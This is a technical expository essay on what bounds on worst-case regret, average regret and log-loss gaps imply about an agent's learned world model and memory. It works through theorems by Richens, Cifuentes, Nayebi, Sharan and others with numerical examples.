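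Although this proof uses a ratio, a bound on worst-case regret would give much the same theorem. One of the two options must have a probability of at least ½, so V* is at least ½ for all these either-or goals. If we instead required a regret of at most ε, the agent could choose an option only if its probability was at least (1 − ε)/2. A ratio bound with δ = 2ε/(1 + ε) sets exactly the same limit. For example, a regret bound of 0.05 would force the same accuracy as a δ of about 0.095.

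### Rare transitions

The error bound shrinks as p gets smaller, but more slowly than p. With δ = 0.1 and a goal depth of 101, a transition of probability 0.001 has an error bound of about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. The goal depth must exceed about 2,200 before the error bound falls below p.

At a depth of 101, the agent could ignore such a transition and still meet the ratio bound, because it has only 50 tries and 95% of the time the transition doesn't occur in any of them. An agent that acts as if the transition were impossible always chooses "at most k", which is the right choice for every k. An outsider who sees these choices can conclude only that p is below about 1.5%. For p = 0.001, the agent first breaks the ratio bound on these goals at 747 tries, a depth of 1,495.

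Richens and colleagues note that for any finite depth, there may be improbable transitions the agent doesn't have to learn. However, their premise covers every goal up to depth n, and some goals not used in their proof reveal much more about rare transitions than the ones it uses. Suppose the environment contains a fair coin. We can then ask the agent to either make the rare transition in a single try or toss a certain number of heads in a row, with its first action again committing it to one or the other.

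Nine heads in a row have a probability of about 0.00195, almost twice that of the rare transition, so an agent with δ = 0.1 must choose the coin. Eleven heads have a probability of about 0.00049, so it must choose the transition. At ten heads, the two probabilities are close enough that it may choose either. Wherever it switches, the outsider learns p to within a factor of about two and a half. The goals have a depth of at most 23, far less than the 1,495 above.

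This argument depends on the ratio. Every option here has a probability of success below 0.01, so an agent could meet a regret bound of 0.01 while choosing either option at each step, or while ignoring the goal altogether.

The premise is correspondingly hard to satisfy. An agent that misjudges a one-in-a-thousand event by a factor of ten does not satisfy it, even if it handles common events perfectly. Every agent that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely on some goals, so they measured average regret instead.

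### Agents with immediate goals only

Theorem 1 gives no information at n = 1, because the denominator in its error bound is zero. Richens and colleagues examine this case in their Theorem 2, which concerns "myopic" agents, whose goals depend only on the state immediately after their first action. They prove that even an optimal myopic agent's policy leaves every value from 0 to 1 possible for each transition probability.

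If the goal is to land in one of certain states, an optimal agent takes the action most likely to lead there, so its policy is a table of the best action for each state and goal. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, every such table is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. An outsider who knows only the table can't rule out such an environment, and so can't rule out any value of p.

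The proof relies on exact ties between actions. If the outsider knew that two actions had different effects, the agent's choice would show which was more likely to lead to s′, but not how likely either was. Theorem 1 overcomes this limitation through repetition, because an agent that chooses between "at most k" and "more than k" is in effect comparing p with the known fraction k/m. In Richens and Everitt's proof, mixing interventions with known probabilities served the same purpose.

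### Two options that will probably both fail

The goals in Theorem 1 are complicated. For example, "at most 25 successes in 50 tries" allows more than 600 trillion different orders of success and failure. Cifuentes proves that much simpler goals are enough. Each of his goals allows only two sequences: the agent either takes action a first and then makes the transition r times in a row, or takes action b first and then misses the transition m times in a row.

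The best policy achieves the first option with probability pʳ and the second with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, so V* is the larger of the two. Suppose that p is at most ½ (if not, we swap the roles of success and failure). The outsider keeps m fixed and raises r until the agent switches from successes to failures. An optimal agent switches where pʳ = (1 − p)ᵐ, which means that

r/m = log(1 − p)/log p.

The right-hand side increases with p, so the switch determines p. Since r is a whole number, the outsider learns r/m only to within 1/m. Converting this back into a value of p multiplies the error by at most about 2 log m, so the total error is on the order of (log m)/m.

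With p = 0.3 and m = 20, the choices are as follows:

| Successes needed, r | Probability of r successes in a row | Probability of 20 failures in a row | Smaller as a share of larger | Choice required when δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0081 | 0.0008 | 10% | successes |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.0008 | 33% | successes |
| 6 | 0.00073 | 0.00080 | 91% | either |
| 7 | 0.00022 | 0.00080 | 27% | failures |

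An optimal agent switches to failures at r = 6. From this switch alone, the outsider can conclude that p lies between about 0.276 and 0.302, even though the agent would hardly ever achieve any of the goals that the inference relies on.

The ratio is essential for these goals because V* near the switch is about (1 − p)ᵐ, which shrinks exponentially with m for any fixed p. With p = 0.3, it is about 0.0008 at m = 20 and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ at m = 100. A regret bound of 0.01 would permit any behaviour in every row of the table, and increasing m to get a better estimate would shrink V* further. The exception is a transition so rare that p is close to 1/m, where (1 − p)ᵐ stays near 0.37. But an optimal agent in that range already prefers the failures at r = 1, and the procedure estimates p as zero.

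The ratio bound also limits how much the agent's imperfection matters. Each additional success multiplies the probability of the first option by 0.3, so a tolerance of 10% leaves the agent free to choose at only one value of r in the table. The uncertainty that δ adds to r/m therefore shrinks like 1/m. In Theorem 1, a small change in k barely changes the odds, so a fixed δ adds an error on the order of 1/√m. The error for imperfect agents therefore shrinks faster with Cifuentes's goals. Theorem 1's goals are slightly better for exactly optimal agents, with an error on the order of 1/m.

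Cifuentes's goals are worse for detecting rare transitions. They can't distinguish p from zero until p exceeds roughly (log m)/m, so detecting a probability of 0.001 takes about 7,000 tries, roughly ten times as many as with the goals in Theorem 1. This is because they set a single rare success against a run of failures, which must be very long before it becomes the less likely of the two.

### Agents that toss coins

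Both procedures so far rely on an agent that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes also extends Theorem 1 to agents that do, but only for δ below ½. Consider an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k", and then pursues its choice as well as possible. Its probability of success is

½P(X ≤ k) + ½P(X > k) = ½.

No policy can succeed with probability above 1, so this agent always achieves at least half the optimum. It therefore meets the standard for δ = ½ on every such goal, and its choices reveal nothing about p.

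With a smaller δ, tossing a coin is no longer good enough once one option is clearly better. Let F be the probability of the likelier option. An agent that chooses this option at most half the time succeeds with probability at most ½, so its ratio is at most 1/(2F). To reach a ratio of 1 − δ, the agent must therefore choose the likelier option more than half the time whenever F is greater than 1/(2(1 − δ)), which is 0.556 for δ = 0.1 and 0.833 for δ = 0.4.

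The outsider now looks for the k at which the agent's preference changes. This may take many queries at each k if the action probabilities aren't directly visible. The error still shrinks like 1/√m for a fixed δ, but the bound is looser. For p = ½, δ = 0.1 and 50 tries, the bound is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

Cifuentes attributes the limit of ½ to the goals having two options. An agent choosing at random among ten mutually exclusive options might achieve only a tenth of the optimum, so such goals could perhaps give a theorem for larger δ. His theorem for the simpler two-option goals also requires δ below ½, but there he imposes the limit only to simplify the proof.

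He then extends the result for randomising agents to environments where the agent can't fully see what state it is in. Surprisingly, the result holds even in the extreme case where all states look alike and the agent never finds out where it is. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make as many tries as it needs, and it may achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. Only the choice of first action, which depends on p, requires any knowledge.

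The extension relies on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If all states look alike and the goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent doesn't need to know p. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to weigh success against speed, since moving at random would no longer be optimal.

### When low regret rules out a constant ratio

For online algorithms, low regret and a good competitive ratio can be incompatible. *A Tale of Two Metrics* (Andrew, Barman and colleagues, 2015) studies a learner that picks a point in each of T rounds. The learner incurs a cost that depends on the point, and may also incur a cost for the distance moved since the previous round. In a data centre, for example, the point could be the number of servers in use, and the movement cost could be the cost of turning servers on or off.

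Regret in this setting is the learner's total cost minus the cost of the best fixed point chosen in hindsight. The competitive ratio compares the learner's cost with that of the best sequence of points, which may change every round. Andrew and colleagues call the ratio constant if it doesn't grow with the number of rounds, T, and look for regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round tends to zero. They prove that no algorithm can achieve both, whether or not it randomises, even if the points lie on a line and the costs are linear.

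Much of the conflict comes from timing. By convention, the learner picks its point before seeing the round's cost when the measure is regret, and afterwards when it is the competitive ratio. The same point is therefore evaluated against a different cost under each measure.

A simplified version of their proof shows the effect. Let the learner choose x between 0 and 1. The cost is 10x in odd rounds and 10(1 − x) in even rounds, and the competitive ratio also counts the distance moved. A learner that sees each cost first can move to 0 for every odd round and 1 for every even round. Its only cost is then the movement, 1 per round, and nothing could do much better. When we calculate its regret, however, we match each point with the next round's cost. The learner is at 0 when the cost is 10(1 − x) and at 1 when the cost is 10x, so its cost is 10 every round. Staying at ½ would have cost 5, so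 its regret grows by 5 per round.

A learner that always stays at ½ has no regret, but its competitive ratio is about 5. Over many rounds, any learner's ratio and average regret must add up to at least about 5, so no compromise can make both small. We can make this minimum total as large as we like by replacing the 10 with a larger number. All of this holds even if the learner knows the whole sequence of costs in advance.

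Andrew and colleagues also prove the same incompatibility when both measures use differences, so the conflict doesn't arise because one measure uses a ratio and the other a difference. They attribute it to the timing and to the benchmarks, one of which is fixed while the other can move.

They further claim that the conflict remains when, under both measures, the learner sees each cost before it moves and incurs a cost for moving. This version is doubtful because their proof divides the rounds into segments and assumes that the learner's regret is not negative in any of them. A learner that sees each cost before it moves can sometimes beat every fixed point, and its gains in some segments can make up for its losses in others.

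Daniely and Mansour (2019), in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*, later proved that both guarantees are possible in a similar setting with finitely many states, where the learner also sees each cost before it moves. Their method combines an algorithm that has a good competitive ratio with others that have low regret. The combined algorithm keeps the original ratio, and its regret against the best fixed state grows only about as fast as √T. With linear costs on a line, choosing a point between the two ends is equivalent, on average, to choosing randomly between the ends, so their result appears to directly contradict this last version of the incompatibility theorem.

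In the theorems about agents, V/V* and V* − V both compare the agent with the same best policy on the same task. An optimal agent has a ratio of 1 and zero regret, so the incompatibility that Andrew and colleagues found doesn't arise between these two measures.

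## Expected regret: what a bound on the average forces

A guarantee that covers every goal is hard to meet, and none of the agents that Richens and colleagues trained came close to meeting it. Nayebi makes a weaker assumption, that the agent's normalised regret is small on average over a stated evaluation distribution. His paper, published in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, covers agents that randomise and agents that can't see the full state of their environment. Most of its results follow from one fact about bets.

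### What a wrong bet costs

Suppose an event has probability p, and the agent must bet on whether it will happen. The margin, m = |p − ½|, is the distance from an even chance. The better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. If the agent chooses the worse bet with probability w, its chance of winning is

V = (1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw.

The best achievable value V* is ½ + m, so the regret is 2mw. Dividing by V* gives Nayebi's Lemma 1:

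normalised regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

Regret is therefore the probability of a wrong choice multiplied by a weight that depends only on the margin.

| Margin m | Chance that the better bet wins | Normalised regret of always choosing wrongly | Highest w at a normalised regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51% | 0.039 | 25.5% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.333 | 3.0% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.667 | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 90% | 0.889 | 1.1% |

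The faulty machine from the earlier example has a margin of 0.4, so an agent that always plays L has a normalised regret of 1 − 1/9, or about 0.889, on it.

Nayebi writes c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) for the weight at a chosen margin γ. The weight rises with the margin, so on any bet with a margin of at least γ, w is at most the normalised regret divided by c(γ). Cifuentes derives the same inequality but assumes low regret on every goal, so he can apply it to any single goal, whereas Nayebi can apply it only to averages.

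### Few wrong bets where the margin is large

In Nayebi's partially observed setting, a test consists of a series of actions and an event, such as a certain reading on a dial. After some history, the agent bets on whether the event will follow from those actions. The history and the test are both drawn from the evaluation distribution, and δ̄ is the normalised regret averaged over this distribution.

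Each wrong bet with a margin of at least γ costs at least c(γ), so an agent with a low average can't make many of them. If such bets make up a share s of the evaluation, Theorem 2 limits the average probability of a wrong choice among them to

δ̄/(s × c(γ)).

If the average regret is 0.01 and half the evaluation has margins of at least 0.4, the agent chooses wrongly in at most 2.25% of the cases in that half. If only 1% of the evaluation has such margins, the formula gives a bound of 112.5%, which doesn't limit how often the agent chooses wrongly in those cases.

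Low average regret may show little about an agent even when many tests have large margins. Suppose p = 0.9 in 99% of the tests and p = 0.1 in the rest. An agent that always bets "yes" then has an average regret of only 0.0089. To exclude this, Nayebi requires p to be at least ½ + γ in at least a share η′ of the tests and at most ½ − γ in at least another share η′. Any fixed answer then has an average regret of at least η′ × c(γ). Such an answer is certain to fail the standard only if the regret bound δ̄ is below that value, so the η′ needed depends on δ̄.

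Testing for both success and failure rules out a constant answer, but it doesn't by itself force the agent to remember anything. Suppose that in half the tests the agent must say whether L will succeed, and in the other half whether it will fail. An agent that has forgotten the warning light can answer "yes" to every test of success and "no" to every test of failure. If one machine in a thousand is faulty, the agent's average regret is about 0.0009.

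### Transition probabilities that are right on average

For agents that see the full state, Nayebi uses the either-or goals from Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues. The agent chooses between "at most k" and "more than k" successful transitions in N tries. The probabilities of the two options add up to 1, so Lemma 1 applies.

An optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which is close to Np. If an agent randomises, an outsider can estimate the median by adding up its probabilities of choosing "more than k" for every k from 0 to N. Dividing the total by N, after a small correction, gives an estimate p̂ of the transition probability.

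A wrong choice with probability w at one value of k shifts the total by at most w. Regret hardly limits w near the median, where the options are almost equally likely, but few values of k are that close. At most about 2t√(Np(1 − p)) of them have a margin below γ, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). For the others, w is at most the regret divided by c(γ). Adding the two contributions, dividing by N and averaging over all transitions gives Nayebi's Theorem 1:

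mean of |p̂ − p| ≤ t/√N + δ̄/c(γ) + a term of order 1/N.

We can choose γ to make the bound as tight as possible. With 10,000 tries and an average regret of 0.01, the bound on the mean error is about 0.032 when γ is 0.25, and more than 0.04 when γ is 0.1 or 0.4.

More tries reduce t/√N but not δ̄/c(γ), and a better proof could not remove this floor. When N is very large, nearly every value of k is far from the median. An agent that misjudges p by 0.1 then chooses wrongly at about a tenth of the values, with a regret close to 1 each time. For long goals, the average regret therefore nearly equals the model's mean error, so assuming that the average regret is small comes close to assuming that the model is accurate.

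This theorem's guarantee weakens gradually as regret rises, whereas Cifuentes's theorem for randomising agents has a cut-off at a regret of ½. An agent that tosses a coin for every choice has an average regret of nearly ½ when N is large, and the model recovered from it assigns every transition a probability of ½.

An agent can have a small mean error and still be completely wrong about one action in one state. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. A mean error of 0.001 allows two of them to be wrong by 1, the largest possible error. Suppose pressing a button in one state always leads to state A, but the agent bets as if it always led to state B. The probabilities for A and B are then both wrong by 1. If the agent makes no other mistakes and can get where it needs to go without the button,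 its average regret is just under 0.001.

Whether 0.001 is a good score depends on the number of states. After any action, the probabilities of the next states add up to 1, so with S states the average transition probability is 1/S. If an agent always chooses "at most k", the model recovered from it gives every transition a probability of zero, so the model's mean error is 1/S. The agent's regret on each goal is at most the probability of more than k successes. Over all k, these probabilities add up to Np, so the agent's average regret is also below 1/S.

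A mean error of 0.001 is impressive with 20 states, where 1/S is 0.05. With 1,000 states, 1/S is 0.001, so the constant policy that undermined the good regulator theorem would achieve that error. The evaluation is again lopsided, because "more than k" is the better choice for only about one in S goals.

The recovered model also covers only what an action would lead to, not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi describes two environments where the agent's choice and the next state are each 0 or 1. In the first, a hidden coin toss determines the next state. In the second, the coin determines whether the next state copies the agent's choice or reverses it. If the agent chose 0 and arrived at 1, choosing 1 would have led to 1 in the first environment but to 0 in the second. However, each next state has probability ½ in both environments, whatever the agent does,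 so even perfect betting can't reveal which one the agent is in.

### Agents that failed completely on some goals

Richens and colleagues had already studied low average regret experimentally. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from a trajectory of random actions, then chose whatever was optimal according to its estimates. The researchers used eleven trajectory lengths, between 500 and 10,000 steps, and trained ten agents at each length.

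The recovery procedure had access only to the agents' choices. It used goals that offer a run of successes or a run of failures, like those in Cifuentes's later proof. At every trajectory length and goal depth, the agents had a normalised regret of 1 on some goals, so no worst-case bound could give any information about them. Yet at the greatest depth, the mean error of the recovered model was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.031 for those trained on 10,000.

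Richens and colleagues also estimated the greatest goal depth n at which each agent's mean regret stayed within 0.04. The mean error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), so agents that could handle goals four times as deep yielded models with about half the error. The worst-case bound in their theorem shrinks at the same rate.

The complete failures are less serious than they sound. Suppose p is 0.3 but the agent believes it is 0.35. Given a choice between 40 successes in a row and 100 failures in a row, it chooses the successes, which are actually more than 250,000 times less likely. Its normalised regret is almost 1, even though the best policy would achieve the goal only about three times in ten quadrillion attempts. A small error in the agent's estimates can therefore break any useful ratio guarantee on goals like this. The average is less sensitive, because the error changes the agent's choice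 only on goals where the two options are about equally likely, either in fact or by the agent's estimate.

For any one agent, deeper goals improved the recovered model only up to a point. With 10,000 steps of training, the mean error fell from 0.066 at a depth of 10 to 0.031 at a depth of 200, and then stopped falling. We would expect about this much error in the agent's own estimates. The agent saw each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.032. (This assumes that the reported mean covers only outcomes that can occur. A mean over all 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome could hardly exceed 0.1, which rules out the reported value of 0.155.) The procedure seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned, including their estimation errors.

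The experiment is good evidence that trained agents can have low average regret even when they fail every worst-case standard, and that their choices then reveal a model that is accurate on average. It is weaker evidence about agents that don't plan with an explicit model, because every agent in the experiment was designed to plan with one. Nayebi's Theorem 1 doesn't quite cover the experiment, because his goals offer two options whose probabilities add up to 1, while two long runs will probably both fail.

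We can't infer from these results that an agent has the right probability for any particular transition. The mean error would also be 0.031 if one transition in 32 were wrong by 1 and the rest were exact. Random exploration is especially likely to miss rare outcomes. An outcome with probability 0.001 has a 90% chance of never occurring in 100 observations, and leaving it out of the model adds almost nothing to the mean error.

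### Bets that don't reveal the odds

The either-or goals reveal a probability because the agent can attempt the same transition many times. When part of the state is hidden, repetition may be impossible. The environment in Nayebi's Proposition 1 works like a hidden switch, which is at 0 with probability r > ½ and otherwise at 1. The agent first sees a blank screen. From the next step onwards, the screen shows the switch's position, which stays fixed whatever the agent does.

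The agent will therefore see either all 0s or all 1s. A test can count one of these sequences, both or neither as a success, so its probability of success is r, 1 − r, 1 or 0. The best bet is "yes" if the test counts all 0s as a success, and "no" otherwise. This rule is the same for every r between ½ and 1, so even optimal fair bets on every possible test show only that r is above ½.

The remedy is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. If an optimal agent prefers the bet to a lottery with a 70% chance of winning, then p is at least 0.7. Nayebi's Theorem 3 uses K lotteries, with chances of winning spaced evenly between 0 and 1, and estimates p by averaging the agent's probability of choosing the bet across them. For an optimal agent, the estimate is within 1/(2K) of p.

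To shift the estimate further, by an amount e, an agent must choose wrongly on about a share e of the lotteries. Its least costly mistakes are on lotteries with odds close to p, where the losses range from 0 to e and average e/2. The average regret is then at least about e × e/2, so e² is at most about twice the average regret. The full proof allows for the spacing of the lotteries, and averaging over histories and tests gives

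mean of (p̂ − p)² ≤ 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

With one lottery and no regret, the bound is ¼, which allows an error of ½, as in the fair bet. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.001, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.067. A hundred lotteries reduce this only to 0.045, because nearly all of the remaining bound comes from the regret. Even with unlimited lotteries, guaranteeing a root-mean-square error of 0.01 would require an average regret of about 0.00005.

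Average regret can also be low when a few estimates are badly wrong. Suppose an event is certain, but the agent always prefers the lottery. The estimate of p is then 0 instead of 1, but the average regret on that test is only ½ because the lotteries win half the time. An overall average regret of 0.001 therefore allows such errors in up to 0.2% of cases.

Nayebi shows that if the agent's predictions change linearly with each new observation, the outsider can also recover the rule for updating those predictions, given enough accurate estimates. The outsider can then predict the results of longer series of actions.

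### The cost of merging histories

To prove that an agent must remember something, we need a test whose right answer depends on the past. Nayebi's Theorem 5 considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation, so only memory can distinguish them. A test separates a pair if the tested event has probability at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other.

If the agent's memory merges the two histories, the probabilities of a wrong bet after each one add up to 1, by the argument of Yamin and colleagues. By Lemma 1, the two regrets then add up to at least c(γ), so their average is at least c(γ)/2.

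Now draw a pair of histories and a test at random. Let Q, the tested mass of merged histories, be the probability that the agent merges the pair and the test separates it. Averaging over all draws gives

average regret ≥ Q × c(γ)/2.

With γ = 0.4, c(γ) is 0.889, so an average regret of 0.001 allows a tested mass of up to 0.00225. For example, the agent could merge one pair in a hundred even if a fifth of all tests separated each merged pair. The tested mass would then be 0.002, and the average regret would be 0.00089 if all margins were exactly 0.4 and the agent made no other mistakes.

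Nayebi also derives a limit for tests that come in groups. If a group makes up a share s of the tests, the tested mass of merged histories within it is at most 2δ̄/(s × c(γ)). With the same numbers, the limit for a group that makes up 1% of the tests is 0.225. He calls the result informational modularity, but a single undivided memory would be enough if it kept the distinctions each group needs.

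Nayebi also considers evaluations that switch between regimes, hidden conditions that can reverse the right bet. When the regime does reverse the bet, an agent with low enough regret must keep track of it. Nayebi compares the variables that track the regime to emotions because they could influence behaviour across many tasks, though he makes no claim about subjective experience. The theorem proves only that the memory differs between regimes when the agent bets, not that one lasting variable influences everything the agent does.

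The average in Theorem 5 is taken over pairs of histories, so it depends heavily on how the tester forms the pairs. If the tester always pairs a sound machine with a faulty one, an agent that has forgotten the warning light has an average regret of 0.444, however rare faults are in ordinary use. If the tester instead draws both histories from ordinary use, with one machine in a thousand faulty, only about one pair in 500 contains one of each, and the agent's average regret is 0.00089. Theorem 5 guarantees only half of this, because a given test counts towards Q for only one ordering of the two histories.

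*Regret Is Weighted Forgetting* (Bennett, 2026) replaces the inequality with an exact formula. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, but the proof is short and easy to check. Cases with the same memory state and the same test form a group, because the agent can't tell them apart. Within each group, some cases may call for "yes" and others for "no". Each case's weight is its probability multiplied by 4m/(1 + 2m), and each side's total is the sum of its weights. The agent does best by betting on the side with the larger total, and it then loses the smaller total. Randomising can't reduce this loss. The lowest average regret possible with a given memory is the sum of these losses over all the groups.

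For the forgetful agent, the side with less weight consists of the faulty machines, whose weight is 0.001 × 0.889 = 0.00089. So only a bound below this weight forces the agent to remember the light. Bennett notes that plain regret uses the weight 2m instead, which gives the threshold of 0.0008 found earlier.

Any regret beyond this minimum comes from betting badly with the information in memory. Suppose the forgetful agent also plays R by mistake in 1% of jobs. Its average regret is then about 0.0098, of which 0.0089 comes from these mistakes and 0.0009 from forgetting the light. It could reduce its average regret below 0.001 by avoiding these mistakes, without ever looking at the light.

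## Log-loss gaps: which distinctions a good predictor must keep

A predictor with a log-loss gap of exactly zero must have a great deal of internal structure. With even a small nonzero gap, it can do without much of this structure, because the gap, like expected regret, is an average. We might have expected a small log-loss gap to force much more structure than a small expected regret, since an agent can bet well without knowing the exact odds, while a predictor has to state them and log loss penalises every error.

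### An average of divergences

Let p(x | h) be the true probability that observation x follows history h, and let q(x | h) be the predictor's forecast. After h, the expected log loss is −Σ p(x | h) log q(x | h) for the forecast and −Σ p(x | h) log p(x | h) for the true probabilities, summed over every possible x. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x | h) log(p(x | h)/q(x | h)).

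If history h occurs with probability w(h), the log-loss gap is the average of these divergences:

gap = Σ w(h) KL(p(· | h)‖q(· | h)).

A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast matches the truth. A predictor with a gap of zero must therefore give exactly the right probabilities after every history that can occur. With a gap of ε, the divergence after a history of probability w can be as large as ε/w. Suppose the gap is 0.01 bits and a history has a probability of one in a thousand. The divergence after that history can be as large as 10 bits, so the predictor could give a probability of less than one in a thousand to an outcome that is certain.

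### What merging two histories costs

Suppose the predictor's memory merges two histories, which have probabilities w₁ and w₂ and call for the forecasts p₁ and p₂. The predictor has to use one forecast q for both, which adds w₁KL(p₁‖q) + w₂KL(p₂‖q) to the gap. The best choice is the weighted average m = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂)/(w₁ + w₂), because any other q adds a further (w₁ + w₂)KL(m‖q). With q = m, the cost of merging is

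w₁KL(p₁‖m) + w₂KL(p₂‖m) = (w₁ + w₂) × JS(p₁, p₂),

where JS is the weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence. It equals the information that the next observation would give us about which of the two histories occurred. It is therefore zero only if both histories call for the same forecast, and it can't exceed our initial uncertainty about which history it was.

That uncertainty is small when one history is much rarer than the other. Merging a one-in-a-million history with any other adds at most 0.000021 bits to the gap, even if the two have completely different consequences. A bound on the gap forces the memory to separate two histories only when merging them would raise the gap above the bound.

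### Causal states and belief states

To reach a zero gap, a predictor that can't reread its past must separate histories that call for different forecasts of the next observation, and also some that call for the same forecast. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R from a random starting point, where R is a fresh random bit each time.

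If the first two bits are 01, the third must be R, which is random. If they are 10, either of them could have been R, so the third bit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if the third bit is 0, the fourth is certain to be 0 after 010 and 1 after 100. A memory that merged 01 and 10 would therefore predict the third bit equally well but, in this case, add one bit of log loss on the fourth.

Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, groups two histories together exactly when they give the same probabilities to every possible future. These groups are called causal states. They are the coarsest memory that predicts as well as the full past, because any coarser memory merges some histories with different future probabilities, which eventually increases the loss. *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014) describes them as minimal sufficient statistics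 for prediction.

Shai and colleagues cite a result by Shalizi and Crutchfield which implies that a recurrent network must keep all this information to predict even the next observation optimally. They add that this is much less obvious for networks that reread the whole history at every step. Such a network could ignore a distinction now and recover it from the history later.

Many experiments use a hidden Markov model, a source whose hidden state changes at random and emits a symbol at each change. An observer can't see the state but can keep a belief state η, a row of probabilities for the possible hidden states. After the symbol x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state

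η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾/(ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the source, if in state i, emits x and moves to state j, and **1** is a column of ones. The belief state determines the probability of every future, so it is always enough for optimal prediction. If two different beliefs give the same probabilities for all futures, the causal states are coarser than the belief states, and the predictor doesn't need to tell those two beliefs apart.

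### A bet at every price

For an event that either happens or doesn't, we can also write the divergence as a total of losses on bets. Let p be the event's true probability and q the forecast. For every price t between 0 and 1, imagine a ticket that costs t and pays 1 if the event happens. The ticket is worth buying if t is below p, but someone who trusts the forecast buys it if t is below q. This leads to a mistake only when t lies between p and q, and the mistake costs |p − t| on average. In nats (units of about 1.44 bits), the divergence is a weighted total of these costs:

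KL(p‖q) = ∫ |p − t|/(t(1 − t)) dt, over t between q and p.

We can check this by differentiating KL(p‖q) and the integral with respect to q. Both derivatives are (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), and both expressions are zero when q = p.

If every price had the same weight, the total would be (p − q)²/2, half the squared error. Nayebi's evenly spaced lotteries correspond to this case, so they bound the squared error. Log loss uses the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1. When q is 0 and p is positive, the integrand near zero is about p/t, so its integral is infinite. A predictor that gives zero probability to a possible event therefore has an infinite gap, however rare the event is.

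Log loss barely penalises a predictor that merely misjudges a rare event. Suppose the event's true probability p is 10⁻⁶ and the predictor's forecast q is 10⁻⁹, which is too low by a factor of a thousand. In a million predictions, the event happens once on average, and the predictor then loses log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, more than it would with the right forecast. It gains back about 1.4 bits over the other predictions, because it was slightly more confident that the event wouldn't happen. The net loss is about 8.5 bits per million predictions, or a gap of 0.0000085 bits per prediction. Forecasting heads on a fair coin with probability 0.4983 would produce about the same gap.

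This leniency follows from the formula, because the large weights near zero multiply losses that never exceed p. The total is roughly p × (log(p/q) − 1) nats, which is proportional to p when the ratio p/q is fixed and grows only logarithmically with that ratio.

### From forecasts to decisions

A small log-loss gap guarantees good decisions on average. Suppose an agent picks the action that looks best under the forecast q, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the action doesn't affect the outcome being forecast. Replacing the true distribution p with q changes an action's expected utility by at most the total variation distance between p and q. The best action can look worse than it is by up to this distance, and the chosen action can look better by up to the same distance, so the regret is at most twice the distance.

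By Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most √(KL/2) when KL is in nats, so the regret is at most √(2KL). Because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, the expected regret over all histories is at most √(2 × gap), or about 0.14 for a gap of 0.01 nats.

Perfect even-odds bets don't guarantee a small log-loss gap, because they don't require exact forecasts. Forecasting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.9 picks the right side of an even-odds bet but leaves a log-loss gap of about 0.33 bits.

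The guarantee also depends heavily on the range of utilities. Suppose a precaution reduces utility by 1 unit and prevents a loss of 10 million units. If the true probability of that loss is 10⁻⁶, the expected loss without the precaution is 10 units, so the precaution is well worth taking. An agent that forecasts a probability of 10⁻⁹ calculates an expected loss of only 0.01 units, so it skips the precaution and loses an average of 9 units more each time than if it had taken it. When we rescale the utilities to lie between 0 and 1, this regret is less than a millionth. A correct bound on the rescaled regret can therefore be very small and still allow a loss that matters in the original units.

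### A short window is nearly enough

*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) contains the strongest result showing that good prediction doesn't require long memory. Let I be the mutual information between a source's past and its future, which measures how much knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the future. They prove that the best predictor restricted to the last ℓ observations has an average gap of at most I/ℓ, so a window of length I/ε is enough for an average gap of at most ε for any source.

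The proof starts from the window predictor's gap at each step, which equals the information that older observations carry about the next one beyond what the window contains. In a block of ℓ consecutive steps, the window always reaches back at least to the start of the block. The gap at each step is therefore at most the information about the next observation that the past before the block adds to what the block has already revealed. Over the block, these contributions sum to at most I, because the past contains at most I of information about the future. The average gap over the ℓ steps is therefore at most I/ℓ.

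For a hidden Markov model with n hidden states, I is at most log n. With 1,024 states, I is at most 10 bits, so a window of 1,000 observations guarantees an average gap of 0.01 bits or less. This holds even if some observations depend on others from millions of steps earlier.

A predictor can achieve near-optimal log-loss without long memory. Suppose a source picks a random ten-bit password at the start and then emits random bits, except that about once in a million symbols it emits a special marker followed by the password. A predictor with a window of 1,000 symbols no longer has the password in its window when the marker appears, so it incurs 10 extra bits of log-loss each time. This is an average gap of 0.00001 bits per symbol, even though the predictor has only one chance in 1,024 of guessing the whole password.

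Sharan and colleagues also prove that for some hidden Markov models, a predictor must remember a window of at least a constant times (log n)/ε to achieve a gap of ε. Retaining everything the past implies about the future can take far more memory than predicting nearly as well. For some sources, it takes exponentially more bits than I.

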